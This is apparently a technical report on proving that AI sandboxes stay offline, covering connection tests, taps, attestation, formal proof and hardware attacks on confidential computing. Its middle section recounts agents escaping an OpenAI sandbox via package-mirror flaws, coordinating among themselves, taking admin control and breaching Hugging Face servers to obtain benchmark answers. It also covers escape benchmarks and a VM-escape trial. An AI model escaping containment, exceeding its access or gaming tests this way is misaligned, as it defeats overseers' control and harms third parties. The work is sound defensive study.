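A connection test is useful only if someone compares the result with the intended policy. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. An engineer who thought an exercise was meant to be online would have seen nothing wrong with a successful connection. The people who write the prompt also need the result, because they tell the model what it can access. Anthropic now recommends that prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming there is no access, so that the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

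### What a failed connection test leaves open

A connection test can prove that a route exists, but it can't rule out every route, because a failure applies only to one attempt from one machine to one address, using one protocol at one moment. The sandbox may allow a different port or address, or it may open a route an hour later.

Testing every combination of address and port is impractical. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 possible TCP ports, for a total of about 280 trillion combinations. At a million attempts per second, testing them all would take about nine years and would not cover other protocols.

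Indirect routes are a bigger gap. In the example environment, the agent machine might fail to contact any outside server directly, but a specially built request to the package mirror would make the mirror contact one. A test of ordinary web connections would also have missed the name lookups that an OpenAI agent used to get data out in September.

An evaluator can improve the test by setting up a server on the internet that records everything it receives. The test program sends requests containing a random code by every available means, including name lookups and requests to the mirror. If the code reaches the server, some route exists, direct or indirect. The program should run on the same machine as the agent and with the same permissions, since a neighbouring machine may have different network rules. Repeating the test during the run would catch some routes that open later.

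Anthropic also tells its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. A capable model may find routes that a fixed script would never test. If the model fails to escape, that is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because another attempt or a better model might succeed.

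Connection tests are best at catching honest mistakes, because a dishonest operator can close a route before the test and reopen it afterwards. Putting the test program in the attested VM's measured image would prove that the program was part of the approved software, but the operator could still block its traffic from outside the VM. A relying party that distrusts the operator also needs evidence that covers the network equipment and cables.

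### Evidence about the network itself

Each of these methods adds something that the agent machine, gateway and mirror reports lack, but each also requires the relying party to trust someone else.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested router or switch | The device started approved software | The device's maker, and whoever sets its rules if the report leaves them out |
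| Network card with its own processor | The card started approved software, which the host's operating system does not control | The card's maker and whoever can reconfigure it |
| Network tap | Which data crossed a particular cable | Whoever built the tap and whoever guards it |
| Inspection of cabling | Which cables were present during the visit | The inspectors, and the guards between visits |
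| One-way link | Data cannot leave through this link | Whoever inspected the link's hardware |
| Slow cable | A maximum amount of data per day through this cable | Whoever inspected the cable and the equipment at each end |

#### Switches and network cards

The IETF's RFC 9683 describes how to attest routers and switches that contain a TPM. The procedure resembles the one for a server, and the reference values normally come from the device's maker.

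In the example, this would show that the switch runs genuine software, but it might not reveal the engineer's forgotten rule, because she changed a setting, not the software. To reveal the rule, the switch would have to extend a register with its rules whenever they change, as an attested gateway can do with its allowlist. The verifier would then know where the switch's rules allowed it to send traffic, but would still need evidence of what was plugged into each port.

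A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and memory. It can run a firewall that examines every packet passing through the card. An agent that took over the server's operating system would still have to get past that firewall. If the DPU can attest its software and rules, the verifier gets evidence from a component outside the agent's control. But the operator may be able to install an ordinary network card in the next slot, and the DPU's report would not reveal it. In a rented server, the cloud company usually controls the DPU, so customers have to trust the company to configure it correctly.

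#### Taps that record every packet

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes using taps to check compliance with an AI agreement between rival states. It assumes that neither side trusts the other or the other's chips, so it does not rely on TEEs.

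The prover, who owns the data centre, must not reveal customers' data or model weights to the verifier. The tap therefore sends out only hashes:

1. The tap hashes groups of packets entering or leaving a cluster of AI servers and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover receives a copy of the same hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
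3. The prover keeps the original data or the means to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to supply the matching data to computers in a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. Computers from the prover, the verifier and a third party check the data against the hashes and repeat the AI work that supposedly produced it. They release only a short verdict, and only if they agree.

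The prover cannot change the record afterwards without causing a mismatch. Cankaya copies the signal with optical splitters, which are made by fusing the glass cores of two or more fibres. They contain no electronics, so inspectors from both sides can examine them under a microscope. The tap itself should be a simple device with fixed logic and no software, so that an attacker has little to exploit.

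Cankaya acknowledges that much of this needs further engineering. One open problem is how much of an AI server's traffic another computer could reproduce, since that traffic includes file transfers and administrators' sessions as well as the model's inputs and outputs. An agent that browses websites would add to the problem because its traffic depends on replies from outside.

Random checks also suit a treaty better than a sandbox. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks include at least one false record is

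P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsifies one record in 1,000. If only one packet in a million breaks the rules, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding it. A secret training run would generate a lot of traffic, but an escaping agent may need only a few messages.

A much simpler tap would be enough for a sandbox that is supposed to be completely offline. An auditor could put it on the cable that connects the room to the outside and treat any traffic from the sandbox as a violation. The auditor wouldn't need to read transcripts or decrypt anything, and the tap would have alerted Anthropic and Irregular as soon as a model contacted the internet.

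However, a tap records only the traffic on its own cable. Cankaya's design assumes that the prover cannot communicate with the monitored servers except through a tapped link, so the verifier still needs evidence from physical security that the list of links is complete.

#### Inspecting the building

Cankaya's plan calls for continuous monitoring of the facility's outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the devices they touch and the cabling of the taps. The verifier installs sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors examine a random selection of the other components. They have to keep visiting, or guards and cameras have to cover the time between visits, because a technician can add a cable in minutes.

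Inspecting cables gives a clear answer if none leaves the room. It is much less informative in an ordinary data centre, where one cable can carry many separate virtual networks and the switches' settings determine which machines can communicate. The engineer's forgotten rule didn't change the wiring, so inspecting the cables would not have revealed it. In a public cloud, a customer usually cannot enter the building and has to rely on what the provider says about the wiring.

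Even a room without network cables can leak data through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping this leakage below kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating it. That limit may be enough to prevent useful secret training, but even one kilobit per second can carry about 11 megabytes a day. An agent acting alone would have trouble using such a channel, because somebody outside has to receive the signal. The risk is greater if the operator cooperates with the agent.

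#### One-way links and slow cables

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In the version Cankaya describes, the sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. Splitters on both sides let an observer check that nothing travels backwards. Cankaya uses this link to bring the verifier's challenges into the sealed room.

An operator could use the same device to supply the package mirror. A computer outside would download packages and send them in through the diode, which would be the mirror's only connection to the internet. An agent that took full control of the mirror still could not send anything out through that link. Because the mirror could not request a package or report a damaged file, people outside would have to choose the packages in advance and send each one more than once. This setup would not work for an agent that relies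 on a model hosted elsewhere, because its prompts have to leave the environment.

Where data must travel both ways, the operator can limit the amount. Gloria Z points out that a cable's physical capacity still limits the traffic even if all the security software fails. A speed limit in a switch's settings is weaker because anyone with access to the control plane can raise it.

A cap on traffic protects model weights better than it protects other people's computers. The commands for attacking a website contain little data, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a cable slow enough to stop the weights from being copied out would probably still have let the models carry out most of those attacks.

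## Unknown vulnerabilities in attested software

The agent can get out by exploiting a flaw in the software on the gateway or the package mirror, even if the operator has closed every route around the gateway and valid attestation reports confirm that both run approved software with approved settings.

### Software identity and software correctness

An attestation report is evidence of software identity, meaning that a particular program, m, started on the machine. A boundary claim also needs software correctness. If X is the set of all inputs that an adversary can send to m, and L is the set of destinations that the operator has named, the claim requires that

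for every x in X, m sends data only to destinations in L.

The hardware computes the hash only from the program's bytes and does not test how the program handles any input. The hash therefore cannot be used to tell whether the program has an unknown vulnerability.

Testing cannot show that attested software is free of vulnerabilities, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A 100-byte request has more than 10^240 possible values, and some flaws appear only after several requests in a particular order. People who review the source code also miss flaws, which is why software makers keep releasing security fixes for code they reviewed years ago.

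An unknown vulnerability is an exploitable flaw that neither the software's maker nor the verifier knows about. Security researchers call it a zero-day.

### An illustrative risk calculation

Let w be the chance that a machine runs the wrong software or settings, and assume the worst, which is that this always breaks the boundary. Let f be the chance that the right software, with the right settings, has a flaw that the agent finds and exploits. Then

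P(breach) = w + (1 − w) × f.

Attestation lowers w. It leaves f alone, because f already assumes that the right software is running.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that attestation reduces w from 10% to 1% rather than to zero, because builders leave some inputs unmeasured and attackers can sometimes defeat the hardware.

| Software | f | Risk without attestation | Risk with attestation |
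|---|---|---|---|
| Large package mirror | 20% | 28% | 20.8% |
| Small, carefully reviewed gateway | 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

Attestation removes about a quarter of the risk for the large mirror and about four fifths for the small gateway. Even perfect attestation would leave 20% for the large mirror. An operator therefore gains most from attestation when its software has few flaws.

Attestation also encourages operators to run identical machines, since one approved hash covers them all, but identical machines share the same flaws. Suppose the agent's traffic must pass through two gateways in a row, each with an f of 20%. If their flaws are unrelated, the agent has a 4% chance of getting through both. But if both run the same image, a request that defeats one will defeat the other, and the chance stays at 20%.

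Using copies of the same software is less of a problem for machines running in parallel than for successive layers. If 50 sandboxes sit behind 50 different gateways, each with an f of 20%, at least one gateway can almost certainly be broken. If the gateways are identical, the chance is 20%, although anyone who finds a vulnerability can then break all 50. This favors using the same image for parallel sandboxes and different software for successive layers.

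### The escape from OpenAI's sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' machines had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and which could connect to the internet to download packages.

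According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began when agents in training runs tried to make Artifactory fetch missing files they needed. An attempt on 8 May failed, but agents succeeded on 26 May. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test used another unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, and by 4 July their traffic had crashed it.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the service, using a separate flaw they had found that the repairs did not cover.

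Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden flag. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. A boundary that would withstand brief, casual probing may not withstand many agents that are stuck on a task and share what they learn.

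OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. It nevertheless missed several flaws in a service that every sandbox could reach.

### What attestation would have shown

Suppose OpenAI had run Artifactory in a confidential VM, and an outside evaluator had checked its attestation reports from May to July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the evaluator could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet | Approved software, no mismatch |
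| 26–29 June | Agents become administrators, then add and run their own scripts | A mismatch, if the machine measured each script before running it |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts the rebuilt service | Approved software, on a kernel with a publicly known flaw |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Approved software, no mismatch |
| 9 July | Agents plant a false copy of a trusted software image in Artifactory's storage | A mismatch, on any machine that measured the image before running it |
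| 19 July | Agents use a public kernel flaw to take over the server | No mismatch, but a version check could have rejected this kernel earlier |

The reports would have looked normal on both days when agents crossed the boundary, because nobody had replaced Artifactory or changed its settings. The agents crossed by sending it requests that it handled badly.

Attestation would have been better at revealing what the agents did after they gained control. Their scripts ran from 29 June, six days before OpenAI's responders found them. At that stage the agents controlled Artifactory but apparently not the kernel beneath it, so a kernel that measured new scripts could have recorded them reliably. Measurement would also have protected against the false software image, although OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

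The kernel flaw is the strongest case for attestation. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used what appears to be the same flaw to break out of Artifactory's container and take over the server. A measurement identifies the exact kernel, so a verifier with a rule against kernels with known flaws could have looked up the version and rejected it. If the verifier had only compared the hash with an old list of approved kernels, it would have accepted the report.

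Rejecting that kernel would not have kept the agents off the internet on 8 July, but it would have obstructed their later move into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that move played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How readily models find flaws

The value of f depends on how good the agent is at finding and exploiting flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measures part of this skill. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, tests whether models can break out of containers, which isolate programs less strongly than VMs do because the programs share the host's kernel.

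In each of the benchmark's 18 tasks, the model gets a container with a deliberate weakness and must read a file outside the container. The weaknesses range from misconfigured settings to kernel flaws, and security experts rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. Each container runs inside a hardened VM, which the AI Security Institute says keeps a model that escapes isolated from real infrastructure.

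Each model tried each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well at levels 1 and 2, succeeded 40% of the time at level 3 and never succeeded at levels 4 and 5. The smaller Claude Haiku succeeded in 18% of its attempts overall. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

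The researchers had to update their results within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding. The newer models had a larger budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so their results are not directly comparable with those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed 31 times, so the larger budget doesn't explain all of the improvement.

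During the benchmark's development, models also found four ways out that the builders had overlooked, two of which used default login details they had left in the VM.

Since the deliberate weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench are all publicly known, the benchmark does not measure whether a model can find new ones. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a less formal trial that did. An engineer with early access to OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber told it to escape from a VM on a Linux computer. The trial had three rounds:

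- The model built its own attack on a recently disclosed kernel flaw and crashed the computer. Trail of Bits counts this as an escape, though the attack did not fully work.
- After the engineer installed every available kernel update, the model escaped through two flaws in a networking library. Developers had already fixed both, but the fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux.
- After the engineer rebuilt the VM software from the latest source code, the model escaped with three previously unknown flaws and a fourth that developers had fixed without recognising it as a security problem.

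The model worked mostly on its own, in sessions of about 12 hours. It could not escape from Firecracker, VM software with far less code, but it did crash the machine. One engineer ran the trial on one computer, with some protections against processor flaws switched off, so it cannot establish a success rate. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's experience, in which agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between late June and mid-July.

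Neither result gives a value of f for a small gateway, which exposes far fewer functions to an attacker than Artifactory does. But evaluators should no longer assume that f is small for large, general-purpose software.

An operator can also lower f by making the agent less likely to attack. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This helps ordinary deployments more than tests of dangerous capabilities, in which testers deliberately remove such restraints.

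### Running less code

The most direct way to lower f is to shrink the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Suppose exploitable flaws occur at random, at an average of one per 100,000 lines of code (another invented figure). The chance that n lines contain at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−n/100,000).

A program of a million lines almost certainly has a flaw. Cutting it to 100,000 lines still leaves a 63% chance of one, and cutting it to 10,000 leaves about a 10% chance. An operator therefore gains little by trimming a few features from a large program, and may do better to replace it with a much smaller one.

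Artifactory shows that unneeded code can contain exploitable flaws. One of the flaws that the agents exploited was in a function kept for compatibility with older software, and another was in the code that handles Ruby packages. An operator whose agents need only Python packages could serve a prepared folder of them from a simple web server that cannot open outgoing connections. The agents could then install only packages that the operator had anticipated, but a request that fooled the server could not make it connect to another machine unless the request also let the agents take over the server's machine.

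Removing a feature can also make a known flaw harmless. In Trail of Bits' trial, the model found a flaw in the VM software's graphics code but couldn't use it, because the VM had no display.

Even a small gateway program usually runs on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. The agent can reach only part of that code, mainly the part that handles network traffic, but the whole kernel belongs to the trusted computing base. Operators can reduce the kernel by switching off features the gateway doesn't need, and attestation lets an evaluator check that the machine runs this reduced version with those features still off.

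### Formal proof

Testing can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. A formal proof can show that software has no flaws that violate a precisely stated property. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs). Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of the kernel and proved that the code follows it on every input, with a computer checking each step. As seL4's documentation explains, the proof also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

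A proof can provide the "for every x in X" statement that a hash cannot. Proof and attestation work well together because a proof is about a program and an attestation report identifies the program that a machine has loaded. Not every proof applies to every processor and configuration, so the verifier needs to check which ones the proof covers. It can then compare hashes to confirm that the machine runs a build that the proof covers.

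A proof also has assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the start-up code, the handwritten assembly and the code that manages the processor's caches and address translation, all of which the developers have reviewed by hand. The seL4 website also lists assumptions about the hardware and about direct memory access, by which devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which one program signals to another by varying how long something takes.

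The main obstacle is size. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 originated, put the kernel's C code at 8,830 lines. A network gateway on seL4 would also need a network driver, the code that interprets internet traffic and the program that applies the allowlist. The kernel's proof shows that the kernel keeps these components apart, but not that the allowlist program makes the right decisions.

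In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a formally verified component that enforces isolation between virtual machines in the commercial cloud run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS now uses it on all cloud servers with its Graviton5 processor. The engine is new code that its designers planned to verify from the start. According to *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial description from the programming-languages conference PLDI, the team proved that the engine behaves as specified and that it isolates the virtual machines.

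The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that, according to AWS, the proof is more than 330,000 lines long. AWS kept the proof manageable by verifying only the isolation. Its existing hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, and the engine checks any action that affects a customer's machine.

Verified isolation addresses escapes from a VM into its host, like the one Trail of Bits saw. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they reached the internet through a service they had permission to use. Even if two VMs are perfectly isolated except for one approved connection, the agent can attack whatever is at the other end. Ruling out that attack would require a proof that the package service contacts only the listed registries, whatever request it receives. Such a proof seems realistic for a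 small, purpose-built program, but not for a product with as many functions as Artifactory.

AWS treats assurance of software's identity and assurance of its correctness as separate products. Slides from AWS (2026) list attestation for its virtual servers as a 2025 milestone and verified isolation as a 2026 milestone. A customer who wants both needs to know which software each one covers.

### Independent layers

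If no single component can be free of flaws, the operator can require an agent to defeat several. OpenAI concludes from the incident that every security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls. The benefit depends on the independence. In the earlier calculation, two gateways with unrelated flaws reduced a 20% risk to 4%. Suppose both take their rules from one control plane, and the agent has a 5% chance of taking that over. The risk becomes

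0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%,

more than double the figure for independent gateways.

OpenAI's environment had several layers of defense before the incident. On 9 July, an agent took control of the VM that surrounded its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, which those controls had to allow.

Artifactory also connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says that agents in isolated sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. On 19 July, agents from a different model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Starting every sandbox from a clean, attested image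 would not have removed that material, because it was in the shared service.

OpenAI has since redesigned the environment. High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the surrounding server cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or opening new routes. It removed Artifactory from the environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads can reach.

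An agent that escapes its sandbox should therefore meet a barrier that its machine does not control. The cluster layer can also limit a supporting service that an agent has taken over. Agents used Artifactory to reach a public bug-tracking site, so apparently nothing outside Artifactory restricted it to package registries before the incident. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only those registries would have blocked that access, despite the flaw in Artifactory.

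Both layers could still fail together at one point. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, but some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Both layers must let this traffic through, so the boundary depends on the service being unable to fetch a page at an agent's request. Some lower-risk workloads may, with case-by-case approval, use the same service to fetch live pages. An evaluator should ask whether the two groups share machines, because an agent that took over a shared machine might gain the live connection.

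Name lookups are another supporting service. Less than four weeks after OpenAI published this plan, one of its agents used them to get messages out.

An evaluator can use attestation to look for software that two layers share. If the event logs of both contain the same kernel hash, for example, one kernel flaw may defeat both layers. The evaluator can't learn from the logs whether the same administrator's password opens both layers or whether one control plane can reconfigure them, and has to investigate those possibilities separately.

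### Continuous automated testing

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. The tests look for new flaws and check that important restrictions still hold, since engineers can weaken a boundary through a series of changes that each seem harmless. Fixing the flaws found this way lowers f. The attacker can be the model the sandbox is meant to contain, as in the tests Anthropic asks of its partners.

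Failed attacks are limited evidence that software is secure. If 300 independent attempts all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a thousand later attempts would still produce almost ten escapes on average. Attempts by one model are also rarely independent, because the model may repeat the same unsuccessful ideas. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tokens a model could use, and they caution that failure within a given token budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

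Test results also go out of date when a better model arrives, as happened within months with the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench.

Attestation makes it easier to apply test results to the machines in use. An evaluator who has attacked a copy of the gateway for a week can record the measurement of the tested image and accept only machines with the same measurement. The results then apply to those machines, with the same uncertainty.

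### Withdrawing reference values

Once someone discovers a flaw, the verifier can remove the affected software's hash from its list of approved reference values. Every machine still running that software will then fail its next check, and any machine whose network access depends on a short-lived credential will lose that access within minutes.

A machine remains exposed for the sum of three periods:

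exposure = time until the defenders learn of the flaw + time until the verifier withdraws the hash + time until the next check.

Fast withdrawal shortens the last two periods, but not the time before any defender knows that the flaw exists, which is when OpenAI's agents crossed the boundary on 8 July. The flaw in the unpatched kernel, by contrast, had been public for weeks, so a verifier that withdrew vulnerable kernels within a day would have rejected the rebuilt machine before it started work.

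The verifier may not withdraw the hash for a long time, even when developers have already fixed the flaw. In the trial by Trail of Bits, the engineer's fully updated version of Linux still contained a networking library with a published flaw. The model combined that flaw with another that developers had fixed but never listed as a vulnerability. A verifier that relied only on public lists of vulnerabilities would have missed the unlisted flaw, and one that trusted the Linux distribution's updates would have missed both. A stricter verifier would reject any version that lacks the developers' latest fixes, including those not labeled as security fixes. The operator would then have to rebuild its image often, and an auditor would have to review each new version.

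Withdrawal also interrupts work. If no repaired version exists, the operator must shut the gateway down or persuade the verifier to make an exception. An operator that controls its own list of reference values can grant itself the exception.

Stored attestation reports remain useful after a hash is withdrawn. When OpenAI learned of the flaws in Artifactory, it had to reconstruct which agents had used them, and when. An evaluator with a dated report for every run can search for the withdrawn hash and find all the runs that depended on the flawed version. The evaluator still won't know from the search whether an agent exploited the flaw, but will know which transcripts and network logs to re-examine.

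## Attacks that forge or undermine the hardware's evidence

A relying party can trust an attestation report only if nobody has stolen the key that signs it. When an AI developer makes a claim about its own sandbox, it often owns the machine that holds the key and has physical access to the hardware. The relying party therefore needs to know how hard it would be for the developer to extract the key, or to alter a protected VM after the hardware has measured it.

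### What the chip makers promise

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the standard assumptions behind confidential computing. A confidential VM should stay safe even if the attacker has administrator rights, runs a malicious hypervisor and replaces the firmware in the server's flash memory. Attacks that tamper with the hardware itself are generally out of scope.

Intel says the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP.

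This arrangement works for a bank that rents a server, because the cloud company keeps strangers out of the building and the chip protects the bank's data if somebody hacks the hypervisor. It works much less well for an evaluator when the developer runs its own data centre, because the evaluator then relies on the developer for physical security while trying to check the developer's claim.

Cryptocurrency networks already have this problem. Many of them let anyone contribute a machine, wherever it is, if it presents a valid attestation report. A lot of money depends on these machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) reports that trusted computing helps build nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain.

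### Reading the memory bus

A processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it along the memory bus, the wires to the memory modules. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket, can record or change the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used one against Intel's SGX and named cloud employees and IT administrators as possible attackers. Later researchers cite a cost of around $170,000 for that equipment.

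In 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out an attack called WireTap for less than $1,000, as SecurityWeek reported. It works on SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who learns the encrypted forms of some known values can recognise them when they reappear.

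The WireTap researchers extracted a key that signs SGX attestation reports. The machine was in "fully trusted status", according to their statement in The Hacker News (2025), so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took 45 minutes.

The follow-up attack matters more for network gateways because it works against confidential VMs on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5, the newer type of memory. The interposer also cost under $1,000 using second-hand parts. Besides physical access, the attack required control of the host's operating system, which a server's owner already has.

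Researchers attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted the key that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX reports. This let them create their own signing keys and sign any report they liked. They also demonstrated that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum blocks, could steal secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. They did not extract an attestation key. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory but does not hide traffic on the bus.

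An operator could defeat an attested gateway by copying the private key that the application uses for the gateway's connections. An unprotected machine with that key can answer in the gateway's place, so the operator doesn't need to forge anything.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the affected platforms and says that the attack does not change Intel's position on scope. AMD plans no mitigations. The makers also cannot easily fix existing chips. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They explain that Intel adopted deterministic encryption so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

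### Giving one memory cell two addresses

A second group of physical attacks lets the attacker change protected memory as well as read it. The processor reads each memory module's capacity from a small chip on the module. In BadRAM (2024), an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, researchers changed the chip's data to show twice the real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same place in memory, and an attacker could use the second to bypass the protection on the first.

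A server can check for such double addresses when it starts. Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, avoids that check by using an interposer to create the double addresses while the machine is running. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory and can be used against attestation keys. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the interposers used in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

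Write access to the gateway's memory threatens a network boundary even if every key stays secret. The operator could start the approved gateway, let the hardware measure it, and then replace the allowlist. Later reports would still contain the approved launch measurement.

AMD has introduced mitigations for some of these problems, according to Shen and Qin. Intel recommends using an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. This mode checks whether memory has changed, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It should help less against WireTap and TEE.fail, whose interposers only read memory.

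### Attacks that need only software

In a side-channel attack, software works out a secret from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or power use. The attacker doesn't have to buy any equipment, but most attacks on confidential VMs require control of the hypervisor. Gloria Z gives two examples from Intel's SGX. Foreshadow let other software on the same machine read protected memory by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. PlunderVolt used the processor's voltage controls to cause errors that leaked keys.

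Researchers have recovered secrets from AMD processors using performance counters, power readings and patterns in encrypted memory. AMD's recent designs restrict what a hypervisor can learn from the counters and the encrypted memory. But side channels are a recurring problem. *SGX.fail* notes that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every kind of TEE.

Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware or microcode. In May 2026, for example, AMD (2026) issued fixes for a flaw that might let a local administrator run code in the security processor that signs SEV-SNP reports. Once a fix is out, a verifier can reject reports that list older versions, but this works only if an attacker with old firmware cannot sign a report that lists the new version.

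AMD's version-specific signing keys are meant to prevent exactly that. Simplified to one layer of firmware, the chip computes the seed for version v by repeatedly hashing its unique secret, the root seed R:

K_v = H^(255−v)(R)

The seed for version 10 takes 245 hashes and the seed for version 11 takes 244. Somebody who steals the seed for version 10 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 9, but cannot reverse a hash to get the seed for version 11. The scheme fails completely if somebody learns R, because they can then compute the seed for every version.

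In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted R from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. An attacker who extracts R can forge reports that claim any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. The attack requires administrator rights on the host and the ability to rewrite the server's firmware. According to *AMD & Intel Roll Out New Linux Updates For Today's Patch Tuesday*, newer firmware fixes the first step of the attack. But no update can make an extracted seed secret again, and Shen and Qin have published their code. An evaluator who distrusts the operator should stop accepting reports from Milan chips.

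| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Effect on attestation | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory module | Protected memory can change after measurement | Partial mitigations |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Memory bus and host software | Stolen signing key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Memory bus | Attestation keys exposed; protected memory can change | Out of scope; integrity mode on newer chips |
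| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX with DDR5 | Memory bus and host software | Stolen key that certifies signing keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Memory bus and host software | Stolen application key | No mitigation planned |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Administrator rights and firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version | Firmware correction for the first step |

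### What a stolen attestation key can do

Anyone who holds a stolen attestation key can sign reports for software that never ran, for as long as verifiers accept the key. A leaked page of memory contains what one program was storing at one moment, such as part of a prompt or a password. That leak can also do serious damage, but the damage usually stops once the owner changes the password.

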